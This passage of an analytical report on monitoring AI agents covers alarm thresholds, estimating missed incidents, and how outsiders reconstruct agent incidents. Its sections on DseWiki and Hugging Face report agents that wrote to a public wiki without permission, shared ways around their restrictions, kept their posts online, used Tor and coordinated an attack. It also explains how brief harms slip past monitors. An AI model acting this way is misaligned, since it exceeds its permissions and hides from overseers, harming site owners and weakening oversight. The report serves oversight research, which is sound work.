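The company can also check whether its threshold matches its priorities. A threshold of 2.87 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 60, which would be right if a miss were 167 times as bad as a false alarm. A company that says a miss is 1,000 times as bad should hire more reviewers or find a better monitor.

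Delay grows quickly as reviewers get busier. If alarms arrive at random and review times vary in the way that simple queueing models assume, the average time from an alarm to the end of its review is

T = s / (1 − u)

where s is the average time spent on one review and u is the share of the reviewer's time that alarms take up. With five-minute reviews, a reviewer who is busy half the time finishes in ten minutes on average. One who is busy 90% of the time takes 50 minutes. Halving the number of alarms in the second case would cut the delay to about nine minutes, so a higher threshold can help the company to respond in time to the incidents it still catches.

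All of these delays are too long for a four-minute exposure, so software would have to close the folder first, and the reviewer would decide afterwards whether that was right.

Wikipedia offers some evidence of what happens when people have to do an automatic monitor's work. ClueBot NG, a program that undoes vandalism on the English Wikipedia within seconds, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) found that the time taken to revert edits almost doubled during these periods. A smaller share of edits was reverted at first, but people and other programs eventually undid the vandalism that had been missed.

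The comparison is more encouraging for lasting harms than for brief ones. A vandalised article stays vandalised until somebody repairs it, so a slower response prolongs the episode. But if an agent has already closed a folder, responding more slowly may miss the incident.

False alarms also affect how carefully people check alarms. Axelsson reviewed research on operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships, and concluded that most would lose faith in a device long before half of its alarms were false. He found no experiments on people who review computer intrusions, so he extrapolated from these other settings, and his article is 26 years old. He also recalls old advice to burglars to defeat an alarm during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. An agent's brief harmful action might go unnoticed for the same reason if it happened among many false alarms.

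A company can use synthetic attacks to measure how the number of alarms affects reviewers. If reviewers recognise a smaller share of these attacks as alarms increase, the extra alarms are causing them to miss attacks they would otherwise have caught.

### ClueBot NG and fixing the false alarm rate first

ClueBot NG's operators choose a false alarm rate and accept whatever detection rate follows, rather than estimating the harm from false alarms and missed incidents. A neural network scores each edit. The operators run it on a random set of edits that people have checked and that were not used to train it, then find the threshold that gives the chosen rate.

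According to the discussion of ClueBot NG's November 2010 trial on Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), the bot's operators first limited false alarms to 0.5% of good edits and soon lowered the limit to 0.25%. One operator reported that the bot caught more than half of all vandalism at that setting.

A Wikipedia editor objected that the anti-vandalism bot's false-positive rate of 0.25% sounded better than it was. He assumed that 10% of edits were vandalism and that the bot caught 60% of it. On those figures, 3.6% of the bot's reversions, or 1 in 28, would be mistakes. At 2,500 reversions a day, it would undo 90 good edits, many of them by newcomers who might never return.

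Both could be right, because he was describing precision and the operator was describing the false alarm rate. The editor's figures imply a precision of 96%, which is high because vandalism is common. With the same detection and false alarm rates, a monitor checking a million runs, 100 of them harmful, would raise 60 true alarms and about 2,500 false ones, a precision of 2.3%. An agent monitor needs a far lower false alarm rate than ClueBot NG to reach the same precision.

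Another editor pointed out that a stricter threshold might not improve precision, since it could halve both the false alarms and the vandalism caught. He suggested using the network to choose edits for people to check, because it could safely flag many more edits than it could undo by itself. A similar division would suit an agent monitor, with one threshold for blocking an action and a lower one for sending it to a reviewer.

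After further complaints, the operator raised the threshold. The bot then raised no false alarms on the 963 good edits in its test set, and he described its false alarm rate as approximately 0.1%. But a detector with a true rate of 0.25% would also raise none on 963 good edits about 9% of the time. The test is therefore weak evidence of an improvement, and even weaker if he chose the new threshold by looking at the same edits.

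In one case during the trial, the bot restored vandalism that somebody had just removed. The operator explained that its training data contained few or no examples of people removing vandalism. A monitor that automatically undoes suspicious permission changes could make the same mistake and reopen the folder at 14:04. The monitor's test data should include agents repairing their own errors.

The bot also avoids reverting the same person on the same article twice in a day, so anyone it has wrongly reverted can repeat the edit. The operator acknowledged that the bot therefore misses a fair amount of repeated vandalism. A similar rule for agents would ignore the second opening of the folder at 14:20.

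Complaints proved a poor guide to the bot's false alarm rate. One user whose edit it had wrongly flagged found the reporting process so daunting that he gave up, and he suspected that most others did too. Counting how often people reverse the bot's decisions can instead overstate the rate. Wikimedia found in an initial analysis that about 10% of anti-vandalism bots' reversions were themselves reversed, but vandals may have made some of those reversals. A company that relies on agents or their users to dispute alarms will face both problems.

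The company also needs to check a threshold everywhere it uses it. Wikimedia's 2026 *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* tested a threshold that staff had estimated on the Indonesian Wikipedia, where they expected about 1% of its reversions to be errors. On the Simple English Wikipedia, it would have reverted about 580 of one week's 4,508 edits, while people and programs together had reverted only 509. Wikimedia's staff concluded that the threshold was probably wrong for that site.

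Monitors that read a model's activations can instead miss harmful behaviour. Zenity Labs compared an ordinary model with one deliberately trained to misbehave, and a threshold halfway between their average scores separated the two perfectly. But when researchers pushed the ordinary model into giving harmful answers, its score stayed on the harmless side, which showed that the test distinguished between the models without recognising bad behaviour.

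### Estimating how many incidents the monitor misses

A company can count its false alarms by investigating its alarms, but it has to estimate the number of missed incidents indirectly because it has no list of them.

A company can estimate how many incidents its monitor misses by planting test episodes and counting how many it catches. If the monitor catches 150 of 200, its detection rate is about 75%, with a 95% interval from 69% to 81%. If it has also caught 60 confirmed real incidents, the company might estimate that 80 occurred and that the monitor missed 20.

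This works only if the planted episodes resemble the real ones. Suppose 180 of the 200 planted episodes last many steps and 20 are short. If the monitor catches 144 of the long ones (80%) but only 6 of the short ones (30%), its overall catch rate is 75%. If most real episodes are short, the company is missing far more than that rate suggests, so it should report results separately by duration.

Random audits can find harms that nobody thought to plant. The company picks runs at random, including ones the monitor did not flag, and has experts read the full records. If they find incidents, the share of audited runs that contain one is an estimate of the true rate.

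If they find none, the rate may still be above zero. When a fraction p of runs is harmful, the chance of finding no incident in n randomly chosen runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 audited runs without an incident, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A rate just below that would still mean about 1,000 harmful runs in a million, ten times as many as in the running example.

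The rule also applies to false alarms. For ClueBot NG's 963 good edits, it gives an upper limit of 0.31% on the false alarm rate, which is higher than the rate before the operator raised the threshold. Bühler and colleagues recorded no false alarms from AgentSpy in the 32 runs in which the agent did not carry out an attack, so its true rate could be as high as about 9%.

Finding rare misses through random audits requires reviewing many runs. The monitor with a 90% detection rate leaves 10 harmful runs among the roughly 990,000 it does not flag, so a random audit of 3,000 of those has only a 3% chance of including any. The company can improve its chances by auditing more of the runs that scored just below the threshold or touched sensitive data. It then has to weight each incident to account for that run's chance of being selected, and it still needs to audit some ordinary-looking runs.

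The rule of three also assumes that the auditor recognises every incident in the traces she reviews. If she overlooks half of them, the upper limit doubles to 1 in 500. This is a serious concern with brief episodes, because an auditor who skims a long trace may miss the two lines that show the incident.

The third method compares two detectors. Suppose one finds 60 confirmed incidents, the other finds 40, and 30 appear in both lists. The second detector found half of the incidents known to the first. If the two work independently, it probably found half of all incidents, so the total is about 80. More generally,

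N = n₁n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each detector found and m is the number that both found. Together the detectors found 70, which leaves about 10 that both missed. Biologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

The formula should be applied to confirmed incidents, not raw alarms. In the week of Simple English edits, the existing bot made about 32 reversions. Automoderator would have made 580, including 28 of the same ones. Treating all these reversions as confirmed vandalism would give an estimate of about 660 bad edits, well above the 509 that anyone reverted.

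Independence is harder to achieve. The two judges that Setia and colleagues compared provide a check, because the researchers knew of 127 harms. One judge found 99 harms and the other found 76, with 66 in common. From these counts, the formula gives a total of 114, which implies that only five harms were missed by both judges. The actual number was 18, because some harms were hard for both to detect.

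Brief episodes are likely to have the same effect, because whatever makes them hard for one detector to find often makes them hard for the other. Suppose there are 50 long and 50 short episodes, and each detector finds 80% of the long ones and 10% of the short ones. Each would find 45 episodes, and about 32 or 33 of those would be found by both, so the formula would give an estimate of about 62 episodes instead of 100.

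Estimating the short episodes separately would remove this bias if the company had enough of them. In this example, each detector finds only five, and the two lists would usually have none in common.

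## What outsiders can learn when agent logs are private

A customer whose invoices were in the public folder cannot read the agent's trace or the storage service's logs to find out whether a stranger copied them. By the time she asks, the folder is private, and unless the company tells her, she will probably never learn that it was open. Researchers, journalists and regulators who study AI agents are usually in the same position.

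### Who holds which record

Several parties may each hold part of the evidence about an episode.

| Holder | Records it may have | What it can establish alone | What it usually cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent's model | The model's recorded reasoning and requested actions | What the agent tried to do and the reasons it gave | What changed in someone else's system |
| Company running the agent | The task, the trace, the agent's permissions and logs of its own systems | Whether the agent exceeded its permissions | What happened on outside sites |
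| Affected site | Edits, requests, network addresses and times | What changed, and who read what | Whose agent it was and why it acted |
| Public | Pages still online, public edit histories and company statements | That something happened, if it left a public trace | Most of the rest |

One organisation may have more than one role. In the folder example, the company runs the agent and can also read the storage service's logs, because it owns the folder. If the company kept the access log, it could answer the customer's question in minutes.

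Outsiders learn least about harms that an agent reverses. If an agent leaves a folder public for months, a customer or security researcher may come across it and complain, which may start an investigation. If the agent closes the folder after four minutes, outsiders can see it only during those minutes. Programs that check websites at intervals are also more likely to catch long exposures. Afterwards, the only evidence may be in private logs, which outsiders have no reason to request.

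### How researchers found the DseWiki posts

In the spring of 2026, AI agents turned DseWiki, an old German website for programmers that any visitor could edit, into a message board. Four AI safety researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, reconstructed what happened without access to the developer's records and published their report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, on 4 September.

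Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarises their timeline. Agents made test edits on a different wiki on 11 May and began posting on DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed and removed the posts on 2 June. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week, and stopped on 22 June. A last burst of edits, on another topic, followed on 1 and 2 July.

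*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) quotes the researchers' best guess, that the agents were doing a web-search task and had permission to read the internet but not to write to it. The agents found a way to write to the wiki anyway, and used it to share answers and techniques for getting around their restrictions. Some agents faced questions that others had already answered, so the shared answers saved them time.

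At the peak, the agents created about 400 pages a day while the moderator deleted about 100, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. The agents also took steps to keep their posts online. The clean-up took about five weeks after the posting stopped, according to Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026), so it ended in late July.

The researchers discovered the activity only in late August, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. By then the moderator had finished deleting the pages, so the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history and public server logs, which the clean-up had not erased. An edit history is an effect log that anyone can read. They also published their data, so others can check their counts and conclusions.

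These pages were deleted by a moderator, not by the agents that wrote them. DseWiki is therefore an example of reconstruction after deletion and provides no evidence about how often agents correct themselves. The method could also work for a self-correcting agent that acted on a site with a public edit history. Most systems that agents work on, including the invoice folder, have no such history.

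After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July, the researchers, acting without a tip, searched the open internet for other agents. They asked a language model, Kimi K3, to list the kinds of websites that agents might be able to write to, and the list included old wikis. A search like this covers only public places that somebody thinks to check.

The agents were also unusually easy to notice on DseWiki. Gulf News reports that the site had received only about ten edits in the previous 20 years, so 13,000 in a week were obvious without a statistical test. A few edits on a busy site, undone within minutes, would be much harder to find.

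### Why the published counts differ

Published counts of the agents' posts range from about 15,000 to 18,000. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* explains most of the difference. Reuters, which broke the story, reported more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki. The researchers counted roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits there and about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined. Several news outlets then reported the 18,000 figure as the count for DseWiki alone.

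These figures are compatible, since "more than 15,000" includes 17,000. However, the researchers decided which edits to attribute to agents, so even the most precise count depends on their judgment.

Reports also differ on how long the episode lasted. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives six weeks, the time from the first test edit on 11 May to the stop on 22 June. Other outlets say about two months, which is more accurate if the July flurry is included.

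Ars Technica also reports that the agents used 3,700 different names. The number of agents may differ, because one agent can use several names and several agents can share one.

### How they traced the agents to OpenAI

About half of the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but this is weak evidence because anyone can choose such a name. Of the suspected agent edits on DseWiki, 98.5% came from addresses on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other companies. The researchers also found related traffic from ChatGPT-User, an OpenAI service that fetches web pages. That service also fetches pages for the public, so the traffic does not identify who was behind the posts.

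The most informative evidence was visits from 13 IP addresses linked to OpenAI on the day before the activity stopped. Mynavi News reports that The Hacker News confirmed that OpenAI owned the addresses. A hoaxer could have invented the names and rented computers from Azure, but would have found it much harder to visit from OpenAI's own network. But the visits could also have come from OpenAI staff investigating somebody else's agents that were using the company's name.

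OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own. The researchers had been right, but outsiders could not have been certain without the company's statement.

The visits are weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew and when. An address in a log shows that a person or program on OpenAI's network opened the site, but not what they understood. The researchers infer that the company found out about the wiki on 21 June and probably stopped the agents the next day. Reuters, which Willison quotes, cited two unnamed people who said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet. That could mean June or August. Reuters also reported that legal advisers had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI said claims that its legal team had discouraged one were false.

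### What the posts could not reveal

The researchers had only the agents' posts. Ars Technica notes that only OpenAI had the recorded reasoning, and that the researchers acknowledged gaps in their understanding of what the agents had done. The posts, which the agents wrote for other agents to read, may leave out failed attempts, actions on other sites and the agents' reasons.

Even the purpose of the task was uncertain. Ars Technica says the task was probably an internal test of the agents' hacking abilities, while the researchers thought it was a timed web search. If the researchers are right, the agents broke their restrictions during ordinary work, which would be more worrying for companies that use agents for research.

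The agents' intentions are also disputed. Some agents used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to Mynavi News, the researchers could not explain why, and did not confirm from the posts that the agents intended to conceal anything. Outlook Business, following Reuters, describes agents discussing ways to hide their activity. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, called the activity a hacking attempt, and OpenAI disagreed based on its own analysis. OpenAI can compare the posts with the agents' reasoning, but outsiders cannot check the result.

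Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many agents came to use the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught later agents where to look, but only OpenAI could check this.

These gaps matter even more when an agent undoes its own action. Suppose one of the agents had changed a setting on another website and restored it a minute later. The researchers would have learned of it only if the agent had mentioned it in a post.

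### Wikimedia's search of its own records

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also checked whether OpenAI's agents had been active on its sites, and published its findings on 5 October. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that the foundation found unauthorised edits, almost all of them tests on pages that general readers do not see. Infobae's *Wikipedia señala a agentes de OpenAI de generar textos irregulares* (2026) cites a count by the site FourWeekMBA, which found that 46 of the 54 links in Wikimedia's published list led to test pages.

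A few edits were more serious and changed the settings of a citation tool. Wikimedia called these edits "potentially malicious" and believes the agents were trying to use the tool to fetch data from other websites.

Wikimedia could also see activity that changed nothing. Agents it believes OpenAI operated made millions of automated requests and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which searches Wikimedia's database of facts. Reading a page leaves no entry in its edit history, so an outsider would have found the edits but missed nearly all of the traffic.

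This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the query service in May. An outage resembles a transient episode in that the service later looks normal, but an outage ends for different reasons and may keep people from working while it lasts. The evidence that the agents caused this one is weak. Infobae reports that Wikimedia, in a separate technical account, blamed "aggressive crawlers" and did not name an operator. Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026) goes further than Wikimedia did and says the agents' traffic seems to have triggered the disruption.

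To estimate the agents' share of the blame, Wikimedia would need to know how much of the traffic at the time came from them. OpenAI could help by matching its agents' traces to Wikimedia's logs, and it says it is working with the foundation to analyse the activity.

Wikimedia found no evidence that the agents had coordinated on its systems or compromised its data. This is more reassuring than if nobody had looked, but the investigation could cover only what the logs still contained several months later. The foundation also complained about how much effort the investigation took. Many smaller websites have neither the staff nor the logs to attempt one.

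### An investigation with access

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack on it from its own logs and recovered roughly 17,600 agent actions, according to the law firm Steptoe. The company could work out what the agents had done to its systems, but not how they had organised the attack inside OpenAI, which OpenAI's private records could help establish.

OpenAI gave outside researchers from METR (2026) and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, access for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could not have established this from its own logs.

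OpenAI set limits on the review. The records came mostly from 7 to 13 July. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the period covered began on 26 June, four days after the posting on DseWiki had stopped. The review therefore did not cover the wiki case, and the public learned of it only from the later report.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who is strongly critical of OpenAI, calls this a cover-up. OpenAI replied that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and would not have belonged in a report on it. Leaving out unrelated activity is reasonable in a report that explains one attack, but it makes the report a poor basis for judging how often OpenAI's agents set up unauthorised message boards. Readers of the August reports had no way to know what had been left out.

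OpenAI could also remove information before publication. METR and Redwood believe some of the removed information was important, and they and OpenAI could not agree on how to describe it. In response to other comments from OpenAI, they made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They did not see OpenAI's own report before its release, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

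These restrictions do little to weaken what METR and Redwood found, such as the 70,000 messages, but they make it much harder to conclude that nothing else happened. If an agent had caused harm on 5 July and reversed it, reviewers working mostly from later records would probably have missed it.

The agents had used an earlier message board, which disappeared when somebody rebuilt the server that held it. No agreement could have given outsiders access to those messages.

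### Why public counts are not rates

A harmful episode reaches the public only if it leaves a trace, somebody finds the trace, somebody connects it to a company, and somebody discloses it. The number of reported episodes is therefore

R = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where N is the true number and the four probabilities are the chances of passing each stage, given that the episode has passed the earlier ones.

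In an invented example, agents cause 1,000 harmful episodes in a year. Of these, 30% leave a usable trace, people find 20% of the traces, and they connect half of those to a company. Even if they disclose every case they have connected, the public hears of

1,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 30

Now suppose that half of the 1,000 harms last and half are reversed. If 50% of the lasting harms leave a usable trace but only 10% of the reversed ones do, 30% of all the harms still do. The public then hears of 25 lasting harms and five reversed ones. Someone who relied on these reports would conclude that agents reverse one harm in six, when they reverse half.

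The number of reports can also rise without any change in how agents behave. If twice as many people search and they find 40% of the traces instead of 20%, the public hears of 60 episodes. Something similar happened in September, when volunteers searched other websites after the DseWiki report appeared. Fortune (2026) reported that they had found several more where agents had apparently acted without permission. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) put the number at 14 or more, although the volunteers had not confirmed much of this activity or traced most of it to a company. The new cases came to light in a few days, but that is little evidence of when they occurred.

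Reports are also a poor way to compare companies. Many of the DseWiki agents put OpenAI's name in their usernames. Another developer's agents could have acted the same way under random names and might never have been identified.

An analyst could estimate the true number of episodes by dividing the number of reports by the product of the four probabilities, but nobody knows these probabilities well. If the first three could each be half or double their values in the example, 30 reports would be consistent with anything from 125 to 8,000 episodes.

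Public databases also add errors. The OECD's collection of AI incidents, which has summaries that the OECD labels as AI-generated, contains two entries for DseWiki, so anyone counting entries would count the event twice. Both entries also give the wrong start date for the activity. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024.

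The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* describes the same case more cautiously and attributes the claims to the researchers. The entry is a useful guide to the evidence but does not independently confirm it. Treating the three entries as separate incidents would count one investigation three times.

The Agent Incident Registry warns against inferring incident rates from its 487 records. The same caution applies to METR's catalogue of agent incidents.

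Researchers can test some reports by recreating the incidents in simulations, as Wang and colleagues did. If a current model does no harm in such a simulation, the original report may still be accurate, because the model may have changed or the public account may have left out an important instruction or setting. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence that an incident never happened, and it cannot show how common such incidents are.

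### Whether a reversed harm would have to be reported

Outsiders would learn more if companies had to keep records, give investigators access to them and report serious harms. These duties apply differently to harms that have been reversed.

Ezell and colleagues point out that incident reporting relies largely on public information, which excludes sensitive evidence such as an agent's recorded reasoning. They recommend that developers and companies running agents keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the agent used, and provide them to investigators on request. These records would be just as useful after an agent has reversed a harmful action. But investigators have to know about an incident before they can request its records, so access rights need to be combined with a duty to report or random audits.

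The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. Its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets these deadlines for the first report:

| Type of serious incident | Days after the developer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
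| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 |

Undoing an action matters most in the first category. If an agent shut down part of a power grid and restored it an hour later, the disruption might not count as irreversible, although the incident could fall into another category if somebody was hurt. The other categories depend on the harm, even if the agent later undid the action. If a stranger copied the invoices while the folder was public, closing the folder would not remove a duty to report.

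The deadlines all run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. If no monitor flags a harm that was later reversed, the deadline never begins, so a reporting rule depends on the company's own detection.

European data protection law fits the folder case more closely. A company has to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning that it has exposed personal data, unless the exposure is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Even a four-minute exposure can require notification. The company would also have a reason to keep its access log, since the log might show that nobody had opened the invoices.

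In the DseWiki case, the European Commission has received a report from OpenAI and begun an inquiry, according to LB.ua's *Агенти OpenAI захопили німецький вікіфорум і тижнями приховували цей інцидент* (2026), which cites Euronews. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, asked whether OpenAI had answered the EU while stonewalling Congress, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules.

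When OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident, it promised a voluntary policy, saying it was "working on a framework for when and how we share AI misalignment incidents" and would give details in the following weeks. It argued that the industry has no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour during training, testing and use. The policy would cover incidents less serious than a conventional cyberattack, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki* (2026).

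That could include many reversed actions, which often do little lasting damage. But OpenAI's announcement, as these outlets describe it, does not specify whether an action still counts once the agent has undone it. A policy that covered only damage remaining at the end of a run would exclude most transient episodes.

Earlier disclosure might also prevent later incidents. Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki case. Nobody can test this claim. The researchers consider the two incidents separate, partly because the wiki agents needed web access for their task and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a sandbox without it. Still, outside attention in June could plausibly have led OpenAI to look for message boards elsewhere.

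Lawsuits are another way to get private records. Steptoe says American courts can order companies to hand over documents, possibly including notes that agents leave for each other. But somebody has to sue first, and a customer who never learns that the folder was open has no reason to.

Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's chief product and technology officer, wants AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify. If every request carried a reliable label, a site could search its logs for one company's agents and find reversed changes as easily as lasting ones. Wikipedia already requires automated editors to disclose themselves and get approval, but the agents in this case did neither. A label would therefore be most useful if the developer's network added it and the agent could not remove it.

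### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons not to publish complete traces. For example, a trace may contain a customer's invoice, and she would not want it made public even if she wanted to know whether it had leaked.

Traces can also reveal trade secrets, including how a company trains and tests its models. This is a stronger objection to publishing traces than to giving confidential access, which OpenAI has already shown to be possible. But the company under investigation may also decide what counts as a secret. An independent person could review disputed redactions, or the final report could at least give the number of removed passages and the reason for each. METR and Redwood could not even agree on a description of some of the information OpenAI removed, so readers cannot judge how much it matters.

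Security is also a concern, because a detailed account of how agents escaped their restrictions may help other people or agents do the same. The DseWiki researchers published posts that discuss such methods, which lets anyone check the findings but also exposes the methods to more people. Withholding technical details until the affected companies have fixed the weakness would reduce this risk without keeping the incident secret.

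A useful notice can be much shorter than a trace. For the public folder, it could give the times when the folder was made public and closed, the kind of data inside, the number of outside downloads and the dates for which logs exist. It should also state whether the agent or a person closed the folder, so that researchers can count how often agents reverse their own actions. None of this would reveal the customers' data or how the model works.
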